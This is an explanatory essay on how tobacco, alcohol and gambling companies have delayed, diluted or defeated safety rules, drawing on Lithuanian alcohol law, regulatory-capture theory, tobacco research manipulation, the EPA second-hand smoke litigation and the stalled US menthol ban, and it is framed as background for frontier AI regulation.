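# How commercial interests have delayed or defeated safety rules for tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and what this means for frontier AI

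## What counts as overriding a safety rule, and how companies contest rules

Governments restrict the sale and marketing of tobacco, alcohol and gambling because these products harm some users and often the people around them. The companies that sell them usually stand to lose money from the restrictions, so they try to shape the rules through lobbying, donations, lawsuits, paying for research and organising allies. Researchers call this corporate political activity, and economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how often it works. The argument now extends to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them) because legislatures have begun to pass safety laws for it too.

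In 2008 Lithuania's parliament adopted a full ban on alcohol advertising, to start on 1 January 2012. Alcohol companies lobbied against it, and parliament revoked it on 6 December 2011, less than four weeks before it was due to start. *Review of the Lithuanian Alcohol Control Legislation in 1990–2020* (Miščikienė, Midttun and colleagues, 2020) records that a near-total ban came into force in 2018.

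### The stages of a rule

A safety rule goes through seven stages, and it can stall or be weakened at any of them. Researchers gather evidence of a suspected harm, politicians take up the issue, a legislature passes a statute, a ministry or agency usually writes the detailed rule, opponents may sue, the rule takes effect, and somebody has to enforce it. Countries order and combine these stages differently. A veto point is a stage at which one body, such as a court, a cabinet or a White House review, can stop or postpone the rule.

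Companies can contest a rule by influencing the evidence behind it. In the United States, the sugar industry gained access to an expert panel of the National Institute of Dental Research and tried to steer government research towards measures that would not reduce sugar consumption, according to Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*. Governments can also drop a proposal because something else seems to have dealt with the problem. When tobacco companies faced a ban on all cigarette advertising in Malaysia, they wrote their own marketing code. This was a voluntary agreement, a promise by an industry to restrain itself, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

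*How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* (Savell, Gilmore and Fooks, 2014) includes the Malaysian case among many others. In the 1990s, when the European Community was considering a ban on tobacco advertising, Philip Morris wanted Denmark to keep opposing it. The company created a Committee for Freedom of Commercial Expression, managed it at arm's length, and recruited more than 50 prominent Danes. In Australia in 1991, manufacturers contested the details of new health warnings on cigarette packs. They decided to support the European version instead, which was smaller and sat at the bottom of the pack.

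Lithuania is an example of the later stages. Its first advertising ban dates from 1995, but the authorities never strictly enforced it. After a challenge, the Constitutional Court upheld such restrictions in February 1997 because of the harm alcohol and tobacco cause. Five months later parliament permitted most alcohol advertising anyway.

Opponents can contest a rule again between its adoption and its start date. In 2011 the Lithuanian parliament banned alcohol sales at petrol stations from January 2016. In March 2015 members registered one amendment to postpone the ban until 2019 and another to limit it to drinks above 15% alcohol from 2018. Petrol station companies said a third of their staff would lose their jobs. In September a drunk lorry driver fatally injured a young policewoman, and the government promised to let the ban begin on time. In December a last attempt to bring full repeal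 to a vote failed by two votes. The ban took effect, and about 600 outlets stopped selling alcohol.

*A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations* (Bhuptani, Boniface and colleagues, 2023) describes how corporate political activity can serve to "prevent, delay or weaken" health policies. The corresponding outcomes are defeat, where a proposed rule never takes effect; delay, where it takes effect late; and dilution, where it takes effect in a weaker form. Repealing the petrol station ban would have been a defeat, and moving it to 2019 would have been a delay. The 15% amendment would have both delayed and diluted it. The label can depend on when the outcome is judged. In 2012 the Lithuanian advertising ban appeared to have been defeated. Since 2018 the outcome has looked more like a six-year delay with some dilution, because the later ban still lets producers show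 a drink's name, brand and origin.

### Why a few companies can outweigh a large public

The standard explanation goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would be worth $20 a year to each of ten million people and would cost each of five companies $30 million a year. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $150 million, so the rule is worth having. But hardly anyone would give up a weekend to campaign for $20, particularly when they would get it anyway if other people did the campaigning. Each company could rationally spend up to $30 million a year to stop the rule, and five companies can agree fairly easily on how to split the spending.

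The public does sometimes organise. A campaign called "For Sober Lithuania" collected more than 60,000 signatures for stricter alcohol policy. When a product severely harms a few people, they have strong reasons of their own to campaign.

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler applied this kind of reasoning to regulation. He treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians with campaign money, jobs and help in turning out voters. As a rule, he wrote, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler conceded elsewhere in the article that not every large industry gets what it wants. His evidence was also thin. He found that American states with short railway hauls, where trucks competed most with trains,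 set stricter weight limits for trucks, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. But states with long hauls may have fewer people per square mile, and so less reason to worry about heavy trucks.

Stigler was writing about companies that want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, raises the same worry about technology law today, that the largest firms will shape new rules to entrench their own position. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have mostly wanted fewer or weaker rules. Influence in either direction can harm the public, so neither a company's support for a rule nor its opposition is enough to tell whether the rule serves the public.

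### A test for regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public it is meant to protect. People use the term freely after any scandal. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think most such claims outrun their evidence, and they set three requirements for anyone who makes one:

1. Say what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
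2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Their definition is also limited to regulation that an industry turns away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", so one lost vote does not qualify. They apply it both to rules that companies obtain and to rules whose content or enforcement companies weaken, and they call the second kind corrosive capture. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good a rule does, but the public is still better off than with no rule.

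Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a rule, or benefited from it, does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual argument to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel makes the son a suspect but does not prove he did it. They are equally wary of revealing documents. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested man expected it. The same caution applies to the internal memos in the tobacco cases, which can be excellent evidence of what a company wanted and tried without showing what made the government act.

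New Zealand's repeal of its smokefree law shows how hard it can be to establish whether an industry caused a rule's defeat. The law, passed in December 2022, would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 1 January 2009, cut the number of outlets from 6,000 to 600 and removed 95% of the nicotine from cigarettes, according to RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024). A newly elected coalition repealed these measures in February 2024, before officials had implemented them. Hoek and Graham-DeMello, in *How did Government and Opposition MPs justify and oppose repealing the smokefree*, compared coalition members' speeches with arguments that tobacco companies are known to use and found strong parallels, "whether deliberate or not".

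Those four words do not meet the causal requirement, and there are other explanations for the repeal. The coalition had just won an election, and Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation that voters have approved less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own. Ait Ouakrim, Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Who pays the price for New Zealand's tobacco backflip?*, note that repeal also preserved the government's income from tobacco tax. The minister responsible said the government still held to its target for reducing smoking and would pursue it by other means. The law was defeated, but this evidence does not show that tobacco companies caused its defeat.

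Carpenter and Moss accept that so high a bar will miss some real capture. The risk is serious where lobbying happens in private because, as Miščikienė and colleagues note, there is often no recorded evidence of pressure from interest groups once a decision is made. A case can therefore fail the test either because the industry did not cause the outcome or because no evidence of its influence survives. Even so, each of the tobacco, alcohol and gambling cases that follow must meet all three requirements to count as capture.

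### What companies do

Savell and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of how tobacco companies fought marketing restrictions between 1990 and 2013. They sorted 18 tactics into six strategies and counted a tactic once for each policy on which a company used it.

| Strategy | What companies did | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lobbied officials, directly or through third parties; commissioned research and technical reports | 44 |
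| Building allies | Recruited other industries, unions and the public; set up front groups; coordinated with rival manufacturers | 42 |
| Offering a substitute policy | Promoted voluntary codes, weaker laws or education programmes | 32 |
| Legal action | Sued or threatened to sue; sought preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules | 15 |
| Weakening opponents | Discredited or neutralised critics | 2 |
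| Financial incentives | Gave gifts; offered jobs to influential people | 2 |

The counts reflect what researchers happened to study, and Savell and colleagues suspect that those in the last two rows are far too low. More importantly, the studies did not always record whether the contested rule passed, so the review cannot show which tactics worked.

The companies also repeated the same arguments. Most often they warned of unintended consequences, such as lost jobs, lost tax revenue or smuggling, or said the rule was illegal. Less often they called it unnecessary or said the evidence for it was weak. Savell and colleagues doubt the accuracy of nearly all these claims. Still, a forecast of job losses or a legal objection can be correct in a given case, so it deserves checking. In Lithuania the forecast of mass unemployment at petrol stations proved false, according to Miščikienė and colleagues,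 one of whom belongs to a coalition that campaigns for alcohol control.

Substitute policies can look like cooperation. In June 2016, while Lithuania was considering a higher drinking age, the seven largest retail chains signed a memorandum with the health ministry and promised to check the ID of everyone who bought alcohol, including pensioners. Trade groups hoped this would make the higher age limit unnecessary. The checks annoyed customers, who mostly blamed parliament, and within weeks parliament restricted them to buyers who might be under 18. The drinking age still rose to 20 in 2018.

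Alcohol and gambling companies work in similar ways. Savell, Fooks and Gilmore (2015), in *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?*, found five main strategies in 17 papers on alcohol. Bhuptani and colleagues compared 19 alcohol and 28 gambling submissions to two UK House of Lords inquiries. Both industries said that harm fell on a small minority and that targeted help was better than rules for everyone. But some gambling operators with no sports betting business supported tighter limits on sports betting advertisements. Companies can fairly say that much of this is also how ordinary democratic politics works.

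### Influence through research

Industry-funded research, which companies with a financial stake in the result pay for directly or through an intermediary, needs its own classification. Legg and colleagues built one, the "Science for Profit" model, from 68 publications on eight industries. It groups 19 strategies under five headings, according to whether companies use them to influence which studies get done and published, how people interpret the results, how far the results spread, how governments use science in their decisions, or how trustworthy the industry looks as a source. All the strategies aim to increase the amount of favourable science in circulation and reduce the amount of unfavourable science.

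None of this requires fraud. Legg and colleagues describe "safe" research, which may be methodologically sound but asks a question whose answer cannot hurt the sponsor. Alcohol companies, for example, have funded studies of alcohol education, which threatens sales less than a tax does. A reader who checks only the methods will miss the bias, which comes from the choice of questions to fund.

Companies have also tried to change the standard of proof. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who are not. Tobacco companies promoted the idea that regulators should disregard any relative risk of two or less. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by a factor of about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3. The threshold would have excluded both, although increases of that size cause a great many illnesses across a whole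 population. The companies tried to write such a threshold into European Union procedure and failed.

Research conclusions also vary with who funds the research. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* (Petticrew, Glover and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis by Barnes and Bero of review articles on passive smoking. The odds that a review would conclude passive smoking was not harmful were about 90 times higher when the tobacco industry had provided funding, and the quality of the reviews did not explain the difference. This is strong evidence of bias in the literature, but it does not show that any government acted on those reviews.

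What we know about these tactics depends heavily on which industries were taken to court. American lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal papers, and researchers have since published almost 800 studies based on them. No comparable archive exists for most other industries. Legg and colleagues found evidence of all 19 strategies for tobacco and only 10 for gambling, but they warn that missing evidence doesn't mean an industry was inactive. The gambling figure may be lower because those companies used fewer of the strategies, or because fewer of their files have been made public.

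## Cigarette makers and the research on smoking, 1953–2006

In the early 1950s medical researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and newspapers widely covered experiments on mice that supported the link. The American cigarette companies worried first about frightened customers. In December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a joint response. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December, and PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to 15 December.

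The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose memo of 24 December described their situation as "a serious problem of public relations". According to Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the companies to pay for science instead of avoiding it, and to use it to create doubt. The companies also agreed that none of them would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. Such a claim would have conceded that other cigarettes were dangerous. As Olson's theory of small groups would predict, a handful of firms could make and enforce this agreement fairly easily.

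On 4 January 1954 the cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They called the mouse experiments inconclusive but added that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research, according to the text reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*. They said they believed their products did not injure health, and they promised to fund objective research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity". A new body run by Hill & Knowlton, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, would hand out the money.

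In 1954 the cigarette companies could fairly say that it was an open question whether smoking causes disease. Kessler (2006), the judge's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a civil fraud case that the US government won, accepts that scientists had reached no consensus on this before the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported in 1964. It was less fair for the companies to tell smokers that they believed cigarettes harmless, because by 1954 they had documented many carcinogens in the smoke, as the court found and the Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* recounts. They also kept calling the question open for more than forty years, about thirty of them after the consensus had formed.

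### How sound studies could mislead

The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had an advisory board of respected scientists, and much of the research it funded was ordinary. But some projects bypassed the board. From 1966 company lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" that lawyers helped to choose and design. Bero, a health policy researcher who has studied the companies' internal files since the 1990s, gives these figures in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

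The choice of research topics could introduce bias before anyone collected data. Two law firms that represented tobacco companies paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease, and of how stress and low-protein diets affect health. These are legitimate topics, since genes and diet do affect disease. But a large body of research on other causes helps a company argue that something other than smoking made a particular smoker ill, even if every paper is accurate.

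Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded a second research body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988 and funded research through it in two streams. Outside scientists reviewed the projects in the larger stream, worth $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993, and 70% of those projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved the projects in the smaller stream, worth $4.0 million. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, and most measured how much smoke people breathed in, not whether it made them ill. Such measurements could support the companies' claim that non-smokers inhale too little to matter. Bero infers from the pattern of grants that the first stream was meant to earn credibility and the second to supply evidence for hearings. This inference is supported by a 1978 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel listed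 finding scientists who could testify for the industry among the purposes of the special projects.

Lawyers could also help cigarette makers keep research secret. American courts let parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents, but they generally exempt work that lawyers prepare for litigation and their confidential advice to clients. A study that passes through a law firm may therefore stay out of an opponent's hands. Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies with this in mind. In 1986 one of them advised that British American Tobacco, a sister company, should stop producing information abroad that could help people suing the industry.

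The companies could also choose which results to release. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German laboratory, INBIFO, and had a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, coordinate its work. He reported the findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. They withheld evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The published work included a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

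A company can mislead the public without any single study being dishonest. Suppose it runs ten careful experiments on a harmful substance, and seven detect the harm while three miss it by chance. If it publishes only those three, each paper is correct and a referee will find nothing wrong, but a reader who collects everything in print will conclude that the substance is safe.

Tobacco companies could avoid peer review by publishing research in symposium proceedings. Scientists published the proceedings of 11 symposia on passive smoking between 1965 and 1993. None were peer-reviewed, and tobacco companies or their affiliates sponsored six. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from these proceedings with 100 journal articles on the same subject. Among the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 20% of the journal articles. The share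 that disclosed who had paid for the work was 22% for symposium articles and 60% for journal articles. Companies then cited the proceedings to regulators and journalists as if they were ordinary scientific literature. A later comparison found that the symposium articles also used weaker methods, regardless of who had paid for them, so only part of the research the industry funded was technically sound.

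The Center for Indoor Air Research funded a study which concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. Witnesses cited the study before several government agencies until a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in it.

### Second-hand smoke and the search for a rival study

Evidence about second-hand smoke posed a new threat to the companies. Smokers could be said to have accepted the risk, but waiters and smokers' children had not, which gave governments a strong reason to restrict smoking in shared places. In 1978 the polling firm Roper advised the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, that its best long-run remedy was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that second-hand smoke was harmless.

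Three years later the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of non-smoking married women. Their risk of lung cancer rose with the amount their husbands smoked, and wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the risk of wives of non-smokers. Witnesses and officials came to cite the study more often than any other in hearings on smoking restrictions.

The industry had a reasonable objection to Hirayama's study. Some women who say they have never smoked do smoke, and smokers tend to marry smokers, so there will be more hidden smokers among the women with smoking husbands. Suppose that second-hand smoke does nothing, that smoking multiplies lung cancer risk by ten, and that 6% of the "non-smoking" wives of smokers secretly smoke, against 2% of the wives of non-smokers. Relative to a true non-smoker, the average risk is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.54 in the first group and 0.98 ×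 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 in the second. The first group's risk is then about 30% higher, entirely because of hidden smokers. But to produce a doubling, as in Hirayama's data on heavy smokers, about 15% of the first group would have to be hidden smokers. The objection therefore depended on whether Japanese women misreported their smoking that often.

The companies set out to show that they did. By then they had a broad strategy for second-hand smoke. At a meeting in London on 17 February 1988, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries, organised by a national coordinator and American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". The Japanese project was an example of this strategy. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, found 48 internal documents about plans for it.

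Two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, had sent a proposal to the Center for Indoor Air Research. Tobacco company officials edited it, changed some of its objectives, and marked the new version as confidential legal work. In April 1991 a Philip Morris scientist wondered in a memo about naming the centre as the sponsor to "hide" the industry's role. Six companies eventually paid for the study directly. British American Tobacco's chief scientist, Chris Proctor, was to direct it behind the scenes and not be named in any publication. The law firm Covington & Burling received $30,000 to manage the study, and an industry consultant, Peter Lee, received $5,000.

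Lee seems to have believed in the work. He wrote in 1991 that good data on misreporting among Japanese women were about the most important thing the debate lacked. The original plan and the first draft named only the Japanese scientists as authors, the second draft added Lee, and from the third onwards he was the sole author. The paper, published in 1995, reported that urine tests had found 22 misclassified women out of 106 who said they had never smoked, and Lee concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". He acknowledged financial support from several tobacco companies, which met the usual standard of disclosure, but the paper did not mention that a tobacco company's scientist had directed the study or that a law firm had managed it.

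Ten years later Yano, who still had the original data, reported that Lee had left out results that did not support the misclassification argument, and that the full data led to a different conclusion. Yano learned that Lee had published the paper only when he saw Hong and Bero's account of the internal files.

Independent evidence kept accumulating. In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, published a large European study that it had begun in 1988. Non-smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer if they were married to a smoker and a 17% higher risk if they were exposed to smoke at work. Increases this small are hard to distinguish from chance in a single study, and hidden smokers, as in the example above, could account for some of the difference. The case for harm therefore rested on many studies together and on what toxicologists knew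 of the smoke. The relative-risk threshold of two that the companies sought in Europe would have excluded the 1998 study.

### The court attack on the US assessment

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released its own assessment in 1992 and formally issued it in January 1993. The assessment classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Tobacco companies had submitted many comments on the drafts. Bero accepts that some of their criticisms were valid and that the EPA improved the report by answering them, but thinks the number of comments probably delayed its release.

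In June 1993 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, a tobacco growers' cooperative and others sued the EPA. Their best argument was that the EPA had not followed the procedure in the Radon Act of 1986, the law under which it had done the research. The act required the agency to consult an advisory group that included industry representatives, and the EPA had left out the tobacco industry. In July 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, a tobacco-growing state, agreed and struck out the report's first six chapters and its appendices. He thought the EPA might well have reached different conclusions if it had dealt with the industry's objections during the research. He also ruled for the companies on a claim that the classification itself was arbitrary, so the judgment was not purely procedural, though it is often called that.

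The EPA appealed, and the appeal took more than four years. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw out the 1998 judgment because the lower court should never have heard the case. Courts could review the EPA's report only if it created legal rights or duties. The report was research that created neither, although it influenced other people, and Congress had expressly barred the EPA from regulating under the Radon Act. The judges did not decide whether the EPA had broken the consultation rule or whether its science was right.

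The companies' side had a fair point. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*, the Washington Legal Foundation argued that a business should be able to contest a government finding that its product causes cancer, because such a finding can severely damage the business. The federal agency that manages government vehicles had already banned smoking in them, partly because of the report. A company could challenge an actual ban in court, but not the finding behind it.

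In a panel in Bero's chapter, Smith, Gilmore and Fooks cite research that found the lawsuit left the report in doubt until 2002 and delayed protective laws. This is plausible, particularly for local councils that feared being sued, but other bodies carried on. California's environmental agency answered the industry's criticisms and in 1997 published a broader assessment that also covered heart disease and effects on children.

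Philip Morris had more lasting success with general rules on evidence. In 1998 Congress passed a law that let people request the data behind federally funded studies, and in 2000 it passed the Data Quality Act, which set standards for the information federal agencies publish. It attached both to spending bills without hearings or debate. Internal files show that tobacco companies worked to unite other industries behind these measures while hiding their own role. Access to data is useful because it lets critics check results, but the laws cover only publicly funded research, so a company can demand a university's data without having to release its own.

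The two data laws come closer than anything else in this history to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The industry's intent is well documented, and the rules moved towards what it wanted. It is harder to show that the public lost more than it gained, or that Congress would have acted differently without tobacco companies, since chemical and other firms wanted much the same thing. The EPA classified second-hand smoke as a carcinogen despite the companies' sustained objections, which a captured agency probably would not have done.

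### Who wrote the reviews

Officials rarely read every study on a question and rely instead on review articles. By the mid-1990s, reviews of passive smoking contradicted one another. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) investigated the reasons. Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for English-language reviews from 1980 to 1995 and found 106.

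Two trained assessors with no disclosed conflict of interest scored the quality of each review by a written protocol. They did not know the hypotheses or any details that identified the articles. They and one of the researchers classified each review's conclusion as "harmful" or "not harmful", and one researcher classified the remaining characteristics. A review counted as industry-affiliated if its author was known to have taken tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

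Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of those 39. The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant.

| Factor | Odds ratio for concluding "not harmful" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Author affiliated with the tobacco industry | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
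| Quality score | 1.5 | under 0.1 to 67.5 |
| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| Review of lung cancer | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| Review of heart disease | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

An odds ratio of 88 compares odds, so it does not mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to find no harm. Suppose one in eight unaffiliated reviews finds no harm, which is odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 88 gives about 12.6 to 1, or about 93 reviews in every 100. The confidence interval is wide because the sample is small, but even its lower end, 16, would be a very large effect.

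The result shows that, in this literature, an author's ties predicted the conclusion better than any other factor the researchers measured. It does not show that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the evidence, and paying them to write more would have produced the same figures. This makes little difference to a policymaker, because the published reviews would be lopsided either way. The finding on quality deserves more caution than it usually gets. Its interval runs from under 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could not determine whether, or how much, quality mattered, only that the link with affiliation remained after adjusting for it. Barnes and Bero recommended that authors disclose financial conflicts of interest and that readers take affiliation into account, advice that applies equally to the trials alcohol companies have helped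 to fund.

The industry explained the disagreement by arguing that journals prefer statistically significant results, so independent reviews miss the studies that found none. Bero calls this argument invalid because about a fifth of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported non-significant results. Calling it invalid seems too strong, since the same research found that non-significant results took about two years longer to appear, which supports a weaker version of the industry's complaint. But even the weaker version can hardly explain why the disagreement followed the authors' funding so closely.

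### How the files became public

Until the 1990s outsiders could prove little of this. In the mid-1990s whistle-blowers circulated internal papers. In 1998 the settlement of a lawsuit by Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield released many more. Later that year the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states, which made millions of further documents public and required the companies to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

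The states had first hoped for a stronger agreement. A 1997 deal led to a Senate bill that would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over tobacco and set penalties of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* reports that the bill failed and the states then negotiated the narrower agreement. That agreement kept the document releases and the ban on the old research bodies from the much more ambitious plan.

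The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under a racketeering law first aimed at organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person over nine months and admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. She found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and publicly denied what they acknowledged in private about second-hand smoke.

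The companies' defence was mainly legal. They argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the requirements of the racketeering law. On appeal, their counsel told the judges that the companies did not agree with the findings of fact but had not challenged any of them. The appeal court upheld the core of the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. U.S., et al* (2010) makes the wider objection that the judgment makes it harder for businesses to take part in public debate. The appeal court had already rejected a version of this argument, because American law does not protect knowingly false statements made to deceive.

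The penalties were light. Late in the trial, political appointees at the Justice Department ordered government lawyers to cut their demand to $14.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. This looks like political interference in the industry's favour, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because an earlier appeal ruling had limited the remedies to preventing future fraud. Kessler held that this ruling barred her from making the companies pay for programmes to help smokers quit. She ordered them to publish corrective statements, to stop using words like "light" and "low tar", and to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years. Tobacco share prices rose to new highs after the decision, according to FindLaw. The companies did not run the corrective statements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's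 *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

The archive also has gaps. According to the Department of Justice, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million for failing to preserve documents. In the British American Tobacco files, every paper whose title suggested it contained details of the company's plan to shape European risk assessment is blacked out.

### Research after disclosure

Disclosure of the industry's files let people prove more about particular scientists and studies. Yano could correct the record on the Japanese study because researchers had found the memos. An official inquiry at the University of Geneva used the files to conclude that Rylander had acted as the industry's agent rather than as an independent researcher. Some medical journals, universities and research charities stopped accepting tobacco money or tobacco-funded papers.

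In 2000, two years after the settlement dissolved the Center for Indoor Air Research, Philip Morris set up a new grant programme with a similar structure. Three of its six advisers had worked with the Center. Philip Morris also took an interest in a report on "reduced-harm" tobacco products that the FDA had commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, an expert advisory body. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) describe how the company's lawyers and consultants profiled the committee's members, attended its first meeting and advised on how to get involved in the process. One outside reviewer of the draft came from the law firm Covington & Burling. The tobacco companies were pleased with the final report, published in 2001, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without their involvement.

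Tobacco companies now do much more science than they did in the 1950s, most of it openly. Braun and colleagues counted 8,077 articles with at least one industry-affiliated author up to January 2022, with a peak of 575 in 2021. The state-owned China National Tobacco Corporation contributed to nearly a third. Most of the work was in chemistry, toxicology and similar fields, and the main health categories each made up barely 1%. This may reflect the companies' old preference for questions that are safe for their business, but it does not show that anyone is distorting the science. Companies that sell e-cigarettes and heated tobacco also have to test them.

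Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, searched the websites of British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International for scientific meetings that their staff attended. They found 213 between April 2012 and September 2021, at which the companies presented 356 posters and 77 talks. The companies rarely sponsored the meetings, and attendance dropped in 2020, probably because of the pandemic. The count covers only what the companies chose to list and leaves out scientists they fund indirectly. A 2014 Philip Morris International briefing listed posters among its tools for engaging scientists, so the company saw a purpose in them beyond reporting results.

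Public bodies organised nine of the meetings. Matthes and colleagues suggest that this could breach Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which tells governments to protect health policy from tobacco interests. But the United States, whose agencies ran eight of the nine, has never ratified the treaty. The FDA, which has regulated tobacco since 2009, organised six, and the EPA, which Philip Morris had sued over second-hand smoke in 1993, organised two.

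## The unfinished US ban on menthol cigarettes, 2009–2025

The 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco banned cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry, chocolate and coffee. It exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour, and left the FDA to decide what to do about it. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022 and sent a final version to the White House in 2023, but the ban never took effect.

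### What menthol does in a cigarette

Menthol, a compound found in mint plants and often made in laboratories, cools and numbs the throat, which makes smoke less harsh and easier for beginners to inhale. Health agencies object to it mainly because they think it leads more people to start smoking and fewer to quit. Their case does not depend on menthol cigarettes being more toxic than ordinary ones, a claim tobacco companies deny.

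*Menthol cigarettes and the public health standard* (Villanti, Collins and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 82 studies of these effects. Among American smokers aged 12 to 17, 56.7% smoked menthol in 2008–2010, compared with 35.2% of smokers of all ages. Young people may simply prefer menthol brands, so a study that followed adolescents for three years is more informative. It found that those who started on menthol were more likely to become regular smokers than those who started on other cigarettes. Ten studies that followed smokers over time linked menthol to less success in quitting. However, two analyses of a national school survey found no link between menthol and having recently started smoking, and researchers cannot randomly assign teenagers to smoke menthol. Several of the reviewers worked for Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking foundation, but the FDA's own 2013 review had already concluded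 that menthol cigarettes probably pose a greater public health risk than other cigarettes.

Menthol is also a racial issue. From the 1950s tobacco companies sponsored jazz festivals, advertised in magazines such as *Ebony* and handed out free samples in Black neighbourhoods. Over 85% of Black smokers now use menthol, compared with about 30% of white smokers (Frank, Hughes Halbert and Beard, 2026, *The U.S. Federal Menthol Ban*). Both supporters and opponents of a ban have used this difference in their arguments.

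### Why Philip Morris supported the 2009 law

Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a US market worth about $70 billion when Congress debated the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) reported a widespread view that negotiators had exempted menthol from the flavour ban to secure the support of Philip Morris. In 2008, seven former health secretaries from both parties urged Congress to ban menthol along with the other flavours. The House committee justified its caution by saying that nobody knew what would happen if millions of smokers suddenly lost their usual product.

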